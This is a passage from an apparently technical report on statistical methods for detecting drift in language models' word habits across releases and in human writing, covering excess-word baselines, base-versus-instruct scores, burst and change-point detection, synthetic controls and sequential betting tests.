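By this standard, 2024 had 454 excess words. The peak during the pandemic was 190, in 2021. A large ratio alone isn't evidence of language model use, since "zika" reached 40 times its expected share in 2017. The researchers therefore sorted the excess words by hand, without seeing which year each came from. The excess words from the pandemic were almost all content words, such as "remdesivir". In 2024, 379 of the 454 were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

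The difference also gives a lower bound on the share of abstracts written with a model's help. Each abstract counts only once for a given word, so if models caused the whole excess of "potential", they were used on at least 5.2% of abstracts. Counting abstracts that contain any word from a set gives a higher bound. The share with at least one of 291 rarer style words was 13.6 percentage points above expectation, and the share with at least one of ten common words was 13.4 points above. The study averaged these two figures to get its estimate of "at least 13.5%".

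Kobak and colleagues used abstracts from earlier years as their baseline. Generating abstracts with a model and searching for similar wording would have required them to guess which models scientists use and how they prompt them. Using earlier years also let them run the same analysis on every year since 2013 for comparison. However, the method can't separate the excess wording of one company's model from that of another's, or a model's wording from that of people who have picked it up.

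### How far to trust a projection

When a word is rising, the formula above equals $3p_{2022} - 2p_{2021}$, which magnifies the sampling error in both years. The projection's standard error is $\sqrt{9+4} \approx 3.6$ times that of a single year's share. With a million abstracts a year, this hardly matters, because the error for a word in 1% of abstracts is about 0.04 percentage points. With 10,000 responses from each release, the error would be 0.36 points, more than a third of the 1% share.

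In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) instead fitted a line to the five years from 2018 to 2022. The value projected for 2024 has a sampling error only about 1.3 times that of a single year's value. But fitting a line to more years assumes that the trend was straight for longer, and they acknowledge that their projection becomes more tenuous the further it gets from 2022.

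Abstracts from before ChatGPT can serve the same purpose as a same-model comparison, because any excess found in them is a false alarm. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, ran this check on nearly 400,000 abstracts. Lee projected 2022 from the previous four years and found no style word more than 0.7 percentage points above its expected frequency. With other target years and longer projections, false excesses reached 2.2 points, even among words at least 1.5 times as common as expected. The Korean verb for "suggest" had a much larger excess in 2026, when it appeared in 21.4% of abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%.

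Changes in formatting can produce much larger false alarms. In Lee's first pass, "conclusion and suggestions" appeared 33 times as often as expected in a year before ChatGPT, because some journals had begun printing section headings inside abstracts. Kobak and colleagues wrote more than 100 search patterns to remove phrases such as "How to cite this article". Logs of model responses need similar cleaning if, for example, a product starts adding a standard notice to every answer.

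### Human text, base model and trained model

In *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) wanted to know which habits a model acquires late in training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers train it further to answer users, which turns it into an instruct model. This training includes supervised fine-tuning and usually preference learning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly.

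The researchers split each of 42,000 abstracts from 2012 to 2021 in half. They had the base and instruct versions of six models (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi) continue the first half, and used the original second half as the human baseline. A program then reduced words to their dictionary forms, so that "delved" and "delving" both counted as the verb "delve". It selected a 50-word window at the same relative position in each text and recorded only whether a word appeared there, so longer answers and repetition within one abstract could not inflate the counts.

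For each source of text $S$, which is human ($H$), base ($B$) or instruct ($I$), the estimated share of windows containing word $w$ is

$$\ell_S(w) = \frac{c_S(w) + \tfrac12}{R + 1}$$

where $c_S(w)$ is the number of windows with the word and $R$ is the number of prompts. The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) is a model's share minus the human share:

$$\text{LAS}_M(w) = \ell_M(w) - \ell_H(w)$$

A word in 18% of a model's windows and 10% of the human ones scores 0.08. The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) adds the base model:

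$$\text{TPS}(w) = \min\{\ell_I - \ell_H,\ \ell_I - \ell_B\} - \max\{0,\ \ell_B - \ell_H\}$$

The first term is positive only if the instruct model uses the word more often than both people and the base model do. The second term subtracts any overuse that the base model already had. In the paper's example, the word is in 10% of human windows, 12% of base windows and 20% of instruct windows, so the score is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

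That score understates the effect of later training, which raised the share by 8 points. The formula counts the base model's overuse against the score twice, once in each term. If the base model had used the word in 15% of windows, the score would be zero even though later training had added 5 points. TPS therefore works better as a strict filter for habits acquired in later training than as a measure of their size.

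Averaged over the six families, the scores separate habits that a comparison with human text alone would put on one list:

| Word | Base model's LAS | Instruct model's LAS | TPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| "these" | 0.022 | 0.162 | 0.112 |
| "furthermore" | outside the top 20 | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| "suggest" | 0.096 | 0.093 | outside the top 20 |
| "result" (noun) | 0.132 | below 0.045 | outside the top 20 |

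The instruct models overused both "furthermore" and "suggest", but the base models already overused "suggest" to the same degree. Later training reduced the overuse of "result". Across all words, the instruct version was closer to human usage than the base version in five of the six families. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, this pattern reversed in four families.

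Both scores are differences, so they favor common words. A word that goes from 0.1% of windows to 2.8%, the same 28-fold increase as "delves", scores only 0.027. The researchers note that ratios would catch such words better.

The results hardly changed when the researchers moved the windows at random, made them 40 or 60 words long, or added 8,400 new abstracts. The instruct models also overused 240 of 291 overused words listed by Kobak and colleagues. But in every run the models always chose the most probable next token. If people write "suggest" in 40% of the places where it fits and no other verb is as common, a model with the same probabilities will choose it every time. Some of the overuse, especially in the base models, may therefore come from this setting. Repeating the experiment with ordinary random sampling would show how much of it does.

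### Assigning a habit to a training stage

The word "preference" in the score's name is more specific than the comparison supports. An instruct model has been through supervised fine-tuning as well as preference learning, and a companion paper, *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026), acknowledges that TPS can't separate their effects.

Some developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage, which allows a finer comparison. *The One-Word Census* (2026) used such copies to study one-word answers. When asked 200 times to pick a word, the base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never produced "serendipity". Supervised fine-tuning introduced the habit, and later stages reduced it, to 7% after the first round of preference learning and 2% after reinforcement learning. A comparison of only the base and final models would show a small rise from 0% to 2%, which an analyst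 might blame on preference learning.

Training after the base stage creates a recognizable style outside medicine too. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base and instruct models continue the same human-written openings in fiction, news, essays, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 98.5% of the instruct models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'.

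Developers can run these comparisons on their own models, but outsiders often can't. Juzek and colleagues left out ChatGPT because OpenAI has not published a base version of its models since GPT-4. Open models can be poor substitutes. *Not X, but When* (2026) measured a Mandarin writing tic at 0.94 uses per 10,000 characters in human text and 2.4 to 8.7 in commercial models. In ten of twelve open models, including base versions, the rate was below 0.5. Anyone who tested only those ten would have concluded that models use the construction less often than people do.

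### One release against five baselines

Suppose a phrase appears in 2.0% of one release's responses, and each of the next five releases uses it 20% more often than the one before, giving shares of 2.00%, 2.40%, 2.88%, 3.46%, 4.15% and 4.98%. Suppose also that people use the phrase in 5.0% of comparable texts, and the newest release's base model uses it in 2.5%.

| Baseline for the newest release | Share in the baseline | Newest release relative to baseline |
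|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 4.15% | 1.20 |
| First release | 2.00% | 2.49 |
| Base model | 2.50% | 1.99 |
| Human text | 5.00% | 1.00 |
| Trend projected from the third and fourth releases | 4.61% | 1.08 |

At a 50% threshold, the tester would report drift against the first release and the base model, and no drift against the other three baselines. All five results are correct, but they have different uses.

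The previous release is the right baseline for judging the latest update, because it excludes the effects of earlier updates. The first release shows the accumulated change. The base model shows how much later training added, provided that the tester prompts both versions in a comparable way. Human text shows whether readers would find the wording unusual. In this example they wouldn't, and a human baseline would miss the change, because the drift has brought the phrase up to the human rate.

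The projection nearly cancels the drift because it treats past increases as normal. That makes sense for outside influences, such as a topic that more users ask about every month, but it would fail to flag a model that keeps drifting at the same pace. Kobak and colleagues' formula would have the same problem if someone applied it to 2026, because it would project from 2023 and 2024, years that already contain a great deal of model-written text. Holzwarth and colleagues avoid this by keeping 2018 to 2022 as the base period for every later year.

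### Slow drift

People who monitor streams of data distinguish between moving and fixed references. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of online shopping data, describes a moving reference as a window of recent data that advances along with the data under test. A fixed reference stays at a period before the drift. Comparing each release with the one before it uses a moving reference, so if the threshold is a 50% increase, a series of 20% increases will never be flagged. Comparing each release with the first would flag the third increase, when the share is 73% above its starting point.

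Lowering the threshold to 10% would help only with enough text. With 1,000 independent responses per release, a significance test at the 0.05 level would detect each of the five increases between 9% and 14% of the time, and the full change from the first release to the last about 95% of the time. Detecting the first increase with 80% power would take about 21,500 responses per release, and detecting the full change would take about 600.

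A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. If a developer deliberately makes answers shorter, every later release will differ from the old baseline, and the tester will have to set aside the same finding each time. A fixed baseline can also hide a reversal in the latest update, which a developer would want to know about. The current version of *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures several OpenAI chat models against GPT-4o on a scale where negative values mean less of a trait. For verbosity, GPT-5 scored 0.23, GPT-5.1 scored −0.85 and GPT-5.3 scored −0.58. GPT-5.3 is therefore less verbose than GPT-4o but apparently more verbose than GPT-5.1, its predecessor in the table.

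Using both references takes little extra work if the tester saves every release's responses to the same prompts, which remain available after the company retires the model. The log ratios for the individual steps add up exactly to the log ratio for the whole change, as long as the tester uses the same saved sample of each release in both of its comparisons. For example, five increases of 20% each add about 0.26 to the base-2 log ratio, for a total of 1.32.

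A release from another developer is a less reliable reference. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that GPT, Claude, Gemini and other models moved between 2024 and 2026 from a formal style with many nouns toward more direct and argumentative prose. If two developers' models change in the same way, comparing them will show little or none of that change.

### Human text that already contains model habits

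Human text written since 2023 is a doubtful baseline for the same reason. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that by December 2025, 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of a language model somewhere in the text. For abstracts alone, they estimate 53% for all of 2025 and 68% for December.

The effect on a comparison can be severe. Let $m$ be the share of texts in which a model uses some word, $h$ the share for people writing without one, and $\beta$ the proportion of supposedly human texts that a model has processed. If the processed texts use the word as often as the model does, the measured ratio is

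$$\frac{m}{(1-\beta)h + \beta m} < \frac{1}{\beta}$$

With $h$ at 1% and $m$ at 10%, the true ratio is 10, but against abstracts from 2025, where $\beta$ is 0.53, it would be only 1.7. Even a word that people never use on their own could not reach a ratio of 2 against this baseline, so Graphite's twofold rule would find no tells. The real effect is weaker because authors use many different models and edit the results. It is strongest for habits that those models share.

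Graphite's human articles and Juzek and colleagues' abstracts all predate ChatGPT, which avoids the problem. The weakness of older text is that people's topics and vocabulary have since changed. Wu and colleagues add that human text has to match the model's in register and purpose, because an encyclopedia article and a support conversation follow different norms.

Lists of known model words go out of date too. *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models no longer use "delve" and "intricate". Lee found a similar turnover in Korean, where the verb for "contribute" fell from 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026 while other model words were still rising. A tester who tracked only the model words of 2024 would see them decline but miss the words that replaced them.

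### Prompt panels and production traffic

Juzek and colleagues' half-abstracts are a prompt panel. A panel of medical prompts can't elicit a habit that appears only in casual conversation, and any panel becomes outdated as people find new uses for a model.

Production traffic, the requests that real users send, covers those uses, but its mix of users and topics keeps changing. Scientific abstracts have the same problem because journals open, close and change their subjects. Lee kept only the 1,853 of 2,282 journals that had at least five abstracts in both the base period and the year under study. A company could similarly restrict a comparison to customers who used both releases. This removes the effect of new customers joining, but the remaining customers may still change what they ask for, and the result doesn't cover the new ones.

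Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that authors used a language model in 37% of 2025 papers from countries where most people speak English natively and in 72% of those from other countries. A change in the share of papers from each group would therefore move the overall estimate even if nobody changed how they write.

Reweighting corrects for this by calculating a rate for each group and combining the rates in fixed proportions:

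$$\text{reweighted rate} = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

Here $r_g$ is the rate in group $g$ under the new release, and $w_g$ is that group's share of traffic under the old release. In the invented example below, a phrase becomes 20% more common in both kinds of request while programming requests become a larger share of traffic.

| | Old share of traffic | Old rate | New share of traffic | New rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
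| Personal advice | 40% | 5.0% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Programming | 60% | 0.5% | 80% | 0.6% |
| All requests | | 2.30% | | 1.68% |

The overall rate falls by about a quarter. With the old proportions, the new rate would be 0.4 × 6.0% + 0.6 × 0.6% = 2.76%, which is 20% above the old rate. Ming and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in real data when they measured the share of a model's words that come from Latin or French. In Llama's instruct version, that share rose among nouns and among adverbs but fell overall because the model used fewer nouns and adverbs.

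Reweighting makes the estimate less precise when an important group has shrunk. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 responses from the new release concern personal advice, where the phrase mostly occurs, so the reweighted rate is about as precise as one calculated from 5,500 responses in the old proportions. Reweighting also can't provide a rate for a group that has disappeared, or correct for changes within a group, such as a shift from career advice to relationship advice.

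The groups should be based on users' requests, sorted by the same rules for both releases. If a program sorts conversations by the model's answers, drift in those answers can move conversations between groups. Requests also depend partly on the model. If a warmer release leads people to ask for more personal advice, reweighting removes that part of the release's effect, so the unweighted rate is worth reporting too.

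Giving both releases the same recent requests makes weighting unnecessary, because the mix of requests is then the same for both. OpenAI's simulated deployment works on a similar principle. In long conversations, however, the earlier answers come from the old release. The new release may imitate their wording, which would make the two releases look more alike than they are. Testing the first request in each conversation separately would show whether this matters.

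## Finding the date of a change: bursts and change points in dated text

Every comparison so far starts with one set of responses from before a change and one from after it. A tester who has only a dated record, such as a year of a product's responses, must first find when a habit began. Release dates don't always show this, because a company may give a new release to a growing share of users over several weeks, so that its habits appear gradually, or edit a system prompt without announcing it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's model, on the social network X.

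Companies that host other developers' models also change what they serve. Chauvin and colleagues followed 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider offers a particular model) for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports a change that matched a public changelog entry for January 29, when the provider Together AI redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

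Finding when a change began is also useful within training. OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins as training progressed, and the step at which such a curve starts to rise can help narrow down which reward or batch of data caused the increase.

### Kleinberg's bursts

Burst detection searches a dated record for periods when a term appears more often than usual. Kleinberg (2002) developed the best-known method, described in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, because he wanted to organize his own e-mail, 34,344 messages from four years. Messages containing "prelim", Cornell's word for an exam during the semester, formed three long bursts, one for each of three courses he taught. Each long burst contained two shorter, more intense ones near the dates of that course's two exams.

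Kleinberg then looked for bursts in every word in the titles of papers from database and theory conferences. Most of the strongest bursts were research topics, such as "object-oriented" from 1987 to 1994. Others were habits of wording. "Base" had a burst from 1975 to 1981, largely because many authors still wrote "database" as two words, and "how" had one from 1982 to 1988, when titles like "How to construct random functions" were in fashion. In the presidents' State of the Union addresses, he found a recent surge in contractions such as "we've" and "let's". These changes in wording are the closest parallels to a model's verbal habits, and he found them without choosing the words in advance.

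The simplest version of the method assumes that the source of the text is always in one of two states, a base state with a low rate of mentions and a burst state with a high one. Each day's count has a cost under each state, which is larger the less probable the count would be in that state. For a rare word, the Poisson distribution gives

$$\text{cost}_i(x) = -\ln P(x \mid \lambda_i) = \lambda_i - x\ln\lambda_i + \ln x!$$

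where $x$ is the number of mentions that day and $\lambda_i$ is the expected number in state $i$. Moving from the base state to the burst state costs a further $\gamma \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of days and $\gamma$ is a setting that Kleinberg usually leaves at 1. Moving back down is free. The method looks for the sequence of states with the lowest total cost. Without the switching cost, it would report a new burst every time the count jumped.

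Suppose a word normally appears 10 times a day, the burst state has twice that rate, and the record covers 60 days. The switching cost is then $\ln 60$, or about 4.1. The burst state's advantage on a day with $x$ mentions is

$$\text{cost}_0(x) - \text{cost}_1(x) = x\ln 2 - 10$$

Days with 15 or more mentions favor the burst state, and days with 14 or fewer favor the base state. A day with 17 mentions favors the burst state by about 1.8. Two such days in a row give 3.6, which is less than the switching penalty, but three give 5.4, which exceeds it. A single day with 25 mentions favors the burst state by 7.3, which also exceeds the penalty.

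Sixty days allow more than $10^{18}$ sequences of states, but a program doesn't have to try them all. For each day, it keeps only the lowest-cost sequence ending in the base state and the lowest-cost sequence ending in the burst state, then extends both to the next day. The table shows the search over seven days. All costs are relative to staying in the base state throughout, so a negative number means a burst explains the counts better.

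| Day | Mentions | Burst state's advantage that day | Cheapest path ending in base state | Cheapest path ending in burst state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.8 | 0 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 17 | 1.8 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 17 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.3 |
| 5 | 12 | −1.7 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 19 | 3.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| 7 | 8 | −4.5 | −2.7 | 1.7 |

If the remaining days are ordinary, the path with the lowest total penalty is in the base state on day 7. Tracing it backward gives one burst from day 2 to day 6. The burst includes day 5, although 12 mentions are closer to the normal rate, because leaving the burst state for that day and reentering it, with a penalty of 4.1, would raise the total more than staying in it. A rule that flagged every day above some threshold would have split this burst in two.

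Real traffic also varies in volume, so Kleinberg's version for batches of documents uses the number of documents containing the word out of the day's total, with a binomial distribution in place of the Poisson. A day then doesn't look like a burst just because it had twice as many users.

### Settings and false bursts

The analyst chooses both the rate of the burst state and the switching cost. Kleinberg used a burst rate of twice the base rate for paper titles, but found that 8 or 16 times worked better for two centuries of presidential addresses, where smaller values often gave bursts lasting decades. In the example above, doubling $\gamma$ raises the switching cost to 8.2. One day with 25 mentions then no longer counts as a burst, and a run of 17-mention days has to last five days instead of three. No setting suits every purpose, so a report of a burst should include the settings and say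 whether the burst still appears under reasonable alternatives.

To check that his bursts weren't due to chance, Kleinberg shuffled his e-mail, randomly reassigning the messages to the original arrival times. He scored each burst by how much it lowered the total cost. The scores for all words added up to 369,980 in the real archive and to 25,141 on average in 100 shuffled ones. Most of the structure was therefore real, though the shuffled archives still contained some bursts.

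The switching cost of $\ln 60$ partly allows for searching 60 days, but not for searching many words. If a word's rate stays at 10 a day, the probability that at least one of 60 days has 21 or more mentions, enough for a one-day burst, is about 9%. A scan of 20,000 such words would produce about 1,800 of these false bursts, so any search through a vocabulary needs a correction. One option is to add $\ln 20{,}000$, or 9.9, to the switching cost. If the counts follow the Poisson model and the base rate is right, this keeps the expected number of words with a false burst at one or below. It also slows detection, since a burst at 17 mentions a day must then last eight days to be detected. Counts of words that cluster within conversations vary more than the Poisson model allows, so these words need an even higher switching cost.

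### Change points

Unlike a burst, a habit trained into a model's weights usually lasts until the next release. Kleinberg's method can miss a lasting change because it takes the base rate from the average of the whole record. Suppose a word rises from 10 mentions a day to 20 halfway through the 60 days and stays at 20. The average is 15, and a burst state at twice that rate expects 30. A day with 20 mentions then favors the base state by 1.1 in log-likelihood, so the method reports no lasting burst even though the word has become twice as common. Taking the base rate from a period before the change solves this, but only if the analyst already knows of such a period.

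Change-point detection has no base state to return to. It divides the record into segments and estimates a separate rate for each. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, distinguish offline methods, which search a complete record afterward, from online ones such as CUSUM, which raise an alarm while the data arrive. They describe an offline method by its cost function, its search procedure and its limit on the number of changes. When that number is unknown, the method minimizes

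$$\sum_{k=1}^{m+1} C(\text{segment } k) + \beta m$$

where $C$ measures how poorly a single rate fits a segment, $m$ is the number of changes and $\beta$ is a penalty for each one. More segments always fit better, so without a penalty the method would put a boundary wherever the count changed. With too large a penalty, it finds only the biggest changes or none.

A common choice for $C$ is twice the negative log-likelihood. For word counts, the improvement from adding one boundary then equals G², the keyness statistic, comparing the text before and after it. If the first 30 days contain 300 mentions and the last 30 contain 600, the improvement is about 102. A standard penalty is $\ln n$ for each quantity a boundary adds to the model. A boundary adds two, the new rate and the date, so the penalty is $2\ln 60$, or 8.2, and the method detects the change. If the word rises only from 10 to 12 mentions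 a day, the improvement is 5.5 and the method detects no change. With ten times as much traffic and the same proportional rise, the improvement would be 55, enough to detect the change.

The method can also date large changes more precisely than small ones. When the rate doubles from 10 to 20, moving the boundary by one day in either direction typically makes the counts 20 to 50 times less probable, so the estimate should be right to within a day or so. When the rate rises from 10 to 12, each day of error makes the counts only about 1.2 times less probable, and a boundary ten days from the true date has roughly a one in six chance of fitting better than the true one. This estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a model update on Monday from a system prompt edit on Thursday.

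Binary segmentation is the quickest common search. It finds the best single boundary, keeps it if the improvement exceeds the penalty, and repeats the search within each of the two parts. Because it considers one boundary at a time, it can miss a short burst. If the rate doubles to 20 for four days in the middle of the 60 and then returns to 10, the best single boundary improves the fit by only 2.2. This is less than the penalty, so the search stops without finding either boundary. The two boundaries together improve the fit by 28.3, which exceeds their combined penalty of 16.4.

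An exact search would find both. It works through the record day by day, and for each day $s$ it finds the cheapest way to divide everything up to that point:

$$F(s) = \min_{t<s}\{F(t) + C(y_{t+1},\dots,y_s) + \beta\}$$

Here $t$ is a possible date for the latest change. The best division of the days before $t$ is already known, so the program only has to add one segment. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley, 2011) introduces PELT, which makes this faster by permanently dropping any date that can no longer be the best latest change. The result is still exact, and when changes occur regularly the computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the record.

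Killick and colleagues compared the two searches on wave heights from a buoy in the North Atlantic, looking for changes between stormy and calm periods. PELT found 17 changes. Binary segmentation found 6, and it found none between 2008 and 2012 even though there were storms every winter. A record of daily word counts for one term is short enough for an exact search like PELT, so there is little reason to accept the approximation from binary segmentation.

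All of this assumes that the rate jumps. If a company introduces a release over three weeks, the rate climbs gradually, and the method will either place one boundary somewhere in the climb or split the climb into several steps. A model in which the slope changes describes this gradual change better.

### ChatGPT's favorite words in podcasts

A change point shows when a word's frequency changed, but the word may have been rising everywhere for other reasons. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, faced this problem when they asked whether people had begun to speak like ChatGPT. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 737,083 hours of podcasts, which they screened for unscripted conversation to exclude speakers reading model-written text aloud.

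To identify ChatGPT's word preferences, the researchers had GPT models edit human texts and compared word frequencies before and after. The results also show drift between releases. In research abstracts, GPT-3.5 Turbo's editing multiplied the odds that "delve" appeared by about 380, GPT-4 Turbo's by 100 and GPT-4o's by 40, while GPT-5's reduced them by about 30%.

For each favored word, they then estimated how common it would have been in podcasts if ChatGPT had never come out. The estimate, called a synthetic control, is a weighted average of other words' frequencies. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the favored word, because a rise in "delve" might come at the expense of "explore". They also excluded words that GPT models clearly over- or underused. From the rest, they took the 100 words whose frequencies had changed most similarly to the favored word's in the six years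 before ChatGPT's release, and chose the weights that best reproduced the favored word's frequency over those years. They then applied the same weights to the 100 words' frequencies after the release.

In an invented example, a word goes from 10 to 18 episodes per thousand, while its control goes from 10 to 12.5. Comparing the word before and after gives a rise of 80%, but part of that would have happened anyway. Compared with the control, the word is 44% more common.

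The study reports that figure for "delve" in science and technology podcasts 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, with a 95% interval from 22% to 63%. The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, with a slight decline in sports podcasts. The researchers then repeated the procedure for each of the 100 comparison words, as though ChatGPT used it unusually often. None departed from its own control as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, the lowest this test can produce. Leaving out the ten podcasts that used "delve" most made almost no difference. *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, a separate study of 22.1 million words from unscripted podcasts, also found a moderate rise in words associated with language models.

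The rise in "delve" was a burst. Use of the word peaked around mid-2024, and in the final six months of data, ending in April 2026, it was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word because they had come to associate it with AI. The later figures are less certain, because the weights come from years before the release and usage of the comparison words may have diverged since.

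The researchers also tested words other than "delve". They fitted a line to the gap between each word and its control and let the slope change when ChatGPT came out. The slope increased for 28 of the 36 words that GPT models favored most. When the researchers moved the assumed date of the change through the record month by month, the 28 dates whose follow-up period ended before the release showed almost no average effect. The effect was strongest at September 2023, about nine months after the release, so an analyst who knew nothing of ChatGPT and looked only for the strongest change would have dated it to that month. People took time to pick up the words, and the logs of a product that adopts a new model gradually would show a similar delay.

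### From a date to a cause

News events also change word counts. When Yakura and colleagues ran the same analysis without selecting ChatGPT's favorite words, the four steepest declines among 3,535 words were "pandemic", "vaccine", "corona" and "virus". "GPU" and "Python" rose alongside "delve". The synthetic control didn't remove these changes, because it removes only trends that the comparison words share, and they didn't share the cause of the decline in "vaccine". A viral joke about goblins would similarly change word counts in a chatbot's logs, because users would ask about it and the model would answer.

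Sorting words into topic and style, as Kobak and colleagues did by hand for medical abstracts, helps somewhat. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026) scanned 10,000 words in computer science abstracts from 2013 to 2025 and used a judge model to decide whether each change reflected a research topic or a way of writing. The scan also looked for words that rose and then fell, again using rules set by hand. The peak had to be at least 1.5 times the starting frequency, and the final frequency no more than 95% of the peak. The second rule excludes little, since the last value of any noisy series is usually a few percent below its highest.

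Changes in measurement can be just as misleading. Yakura and colleagues noticed an unnatural increase in "um" in YouTube's own transcripts from about May 2020. They suspected that YouTube had switched to transcription software that wrote fillers down, so they retranscribed all the recordings with one fixed program. A company could create a similar change point in its logs by changing how it samples or stores conversations.

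For a chatbot, the best control is often the same word's count in responses from a model that did not change. If a developer keeps serving an older release to some users, users' jokes about goblins should raise the count in both releases, while a change in the model should raise it only in the newer one. A gradual rollout can provide this control without extra work. If the company assigns users to the new release at random, it can compare the two groups on the same days and doesn't need to infer the date of the change.

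Even this control isn't perfectly isolated, because people carry words from one conversation to another. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues, 496 people played a guessing game with a chatbot that kept to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". When they later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Users who pick up a new release's vocabulary may type it into other products, whose models then repeat it. Counting only responses to prompts that don't contain the word reduces the problem.

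No published study appears to have run burst detection on a language model's own output logs. Research on changing APIs dates changes in a model's probabilities or short test answers, which doesn't show which habit changed. Xie comes close in theory, proposing that operators reduce a deployed system's behavior to a series of numbers and search it for change points. The series could be a daily word count, but Xie warns that a change in it may come from the prompts, tools or retrieved documents as well as from the model. Developers could test these methods on changes they have already dated. OpenAI, for example, edited GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt on January 22, 2026, and could check whether a search of that winter's logs finds that date.

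## Testing while the outputs arrive: two experiments with running tests

The change-point searches described above apply to a finished record. A team that has just deployed a new release would rather know within hours whether behavior has changed, so it checks the counts as outputs arrive and stops at the first clear difference. An ordinary significance test isn't valid when used this way, because its 5% false positive rate holds only for one look at a sample of predetermined size.

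### Why repeated tests end in a false alarm

Suppose two releases use a word equally often, and a tester repeats a test at the 0.05 level as the sample grows. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 19% after ten equally spaced tests and 32% after fifty, and it keeps rising toward 100% if the tester never stops. This happens because each time the sample grows a hundredfold, the earlier data make up only 1% of it, so the new result is almost independent of the old one and has nearly a fresh 5% chance of being significant.

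Testing a separate batch of data each time produces false alarms even faster. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) gives the example of someone who checks a stable model every day for a year at the 0.05 level. If each day's data are new, that person should expect about 18 false alarms.

Dividing the threshold by the number of looks would prevent this, but the tester would have to decide in advance when to stop looking. The correction would also be much too strict for looks that share most of their data.

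### Betting against "no change"

Testing by betting needs no such plan. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on the upcoming outputs at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If the money grows a lot, the odds were probably wrong, which means something has changed.

Suppose a tester gives the same prompts to two releases and considers only those on which exactly one release uses "goblin". If both use the word at the same rate, each release is equally likely to be the one that used it, so the fair odds are even. On each of these prompts, the tester bets half of their current wealth that the new release used the word. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. These average 1, so the tester can't expect to gain if the rates are equal.

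Jean Ville proved in 1939 how rarely such a bettor gets rich. For any level $\alpha$, Ville's inequality states that

$$P\left(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha\right) \le \alpha$$

when the null hypothesis is true. The reasoning is short. Imagine many testers who each stop betting on reaching a wealth of 20. Their bets are fair, so their average wealth can't exceed 1. If more than 5% of them reached 20, those testers alone would push the average above 1, and the others can't pull it down because nobody's wealth falls below zero. A tester who reports a change only at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often they look.

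Statisticians call this kind of running wealth an e-process, meaning that its expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. The tester can change the stake based on past results but must set it before seeing the next one.

If "goblin" is 2.75 times as common in the new release, as it was after GPT-5.1, the new release wins $2.75/3.75$ of the bets, or about 73%. The logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

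$$g = 0.733 \ln 1.5 + 0.267 \ln 0.5 \approx 0.1125$$

per bet. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, show that such a test needs about $\ln(1/\alpha)/g$ observations when $\alpha$ is small. Here that is $3.0/0.1125$, or about 27 prompts on which the releases differ. The real average is slightly higher because the last win usually takes the wealth past 20.

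Individual runs vary a lot in length. Eight straight wins would be enough to finish, and about 55% of runs finish within 21 prompts and 73% within 34. A one-sided test planned for exactly 34 prompts would detect the change about 83% of the time, so being able to stop early reduces power somewhat at any given sample size. Watching for a fall in the word's use as well as a rise requires a little more data. The tester can put half of the starting money on each direction, and the winning half then has to grow to 40 times its original size, which takes about 33 prompts.

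Testing a million terms with a Bonferroni correction raises the wealth threshold from 20 to 20 million. Because wealth grows exponentially, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 150 prompts on which the releases differ, on average, instead of 27. There are also less strict ways to combine wealth across many hypotheses. At the rate assumed earlier, one mention per 10,000 responses from the old release, the releases would differ on about 3.75 of every 10,000 prompts. The tester would therefore need about 72,000 prompts in total for one term and 400,000 for a million terms. The fixed-size calculations gave 90,000 and 470,000 for 80% power, but the betting figures are averages, and an unlucky run can take several times as long.

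Like other tests, a betting test can give misleading results when it uses repeated answers to one prompt. In the earlier castle example, the 18 answers with "tapestry" would count as 18 wins and raise the wealth to nearly 1,500. A tester looking for a general habit should therefore bet only once per prompt.

### Choosing the stake

The table shows how much the stake affects the average number of differing prompts needed to reach a wealth of 20, using the increases OpenAI reported for "goblin" and "gremlin".

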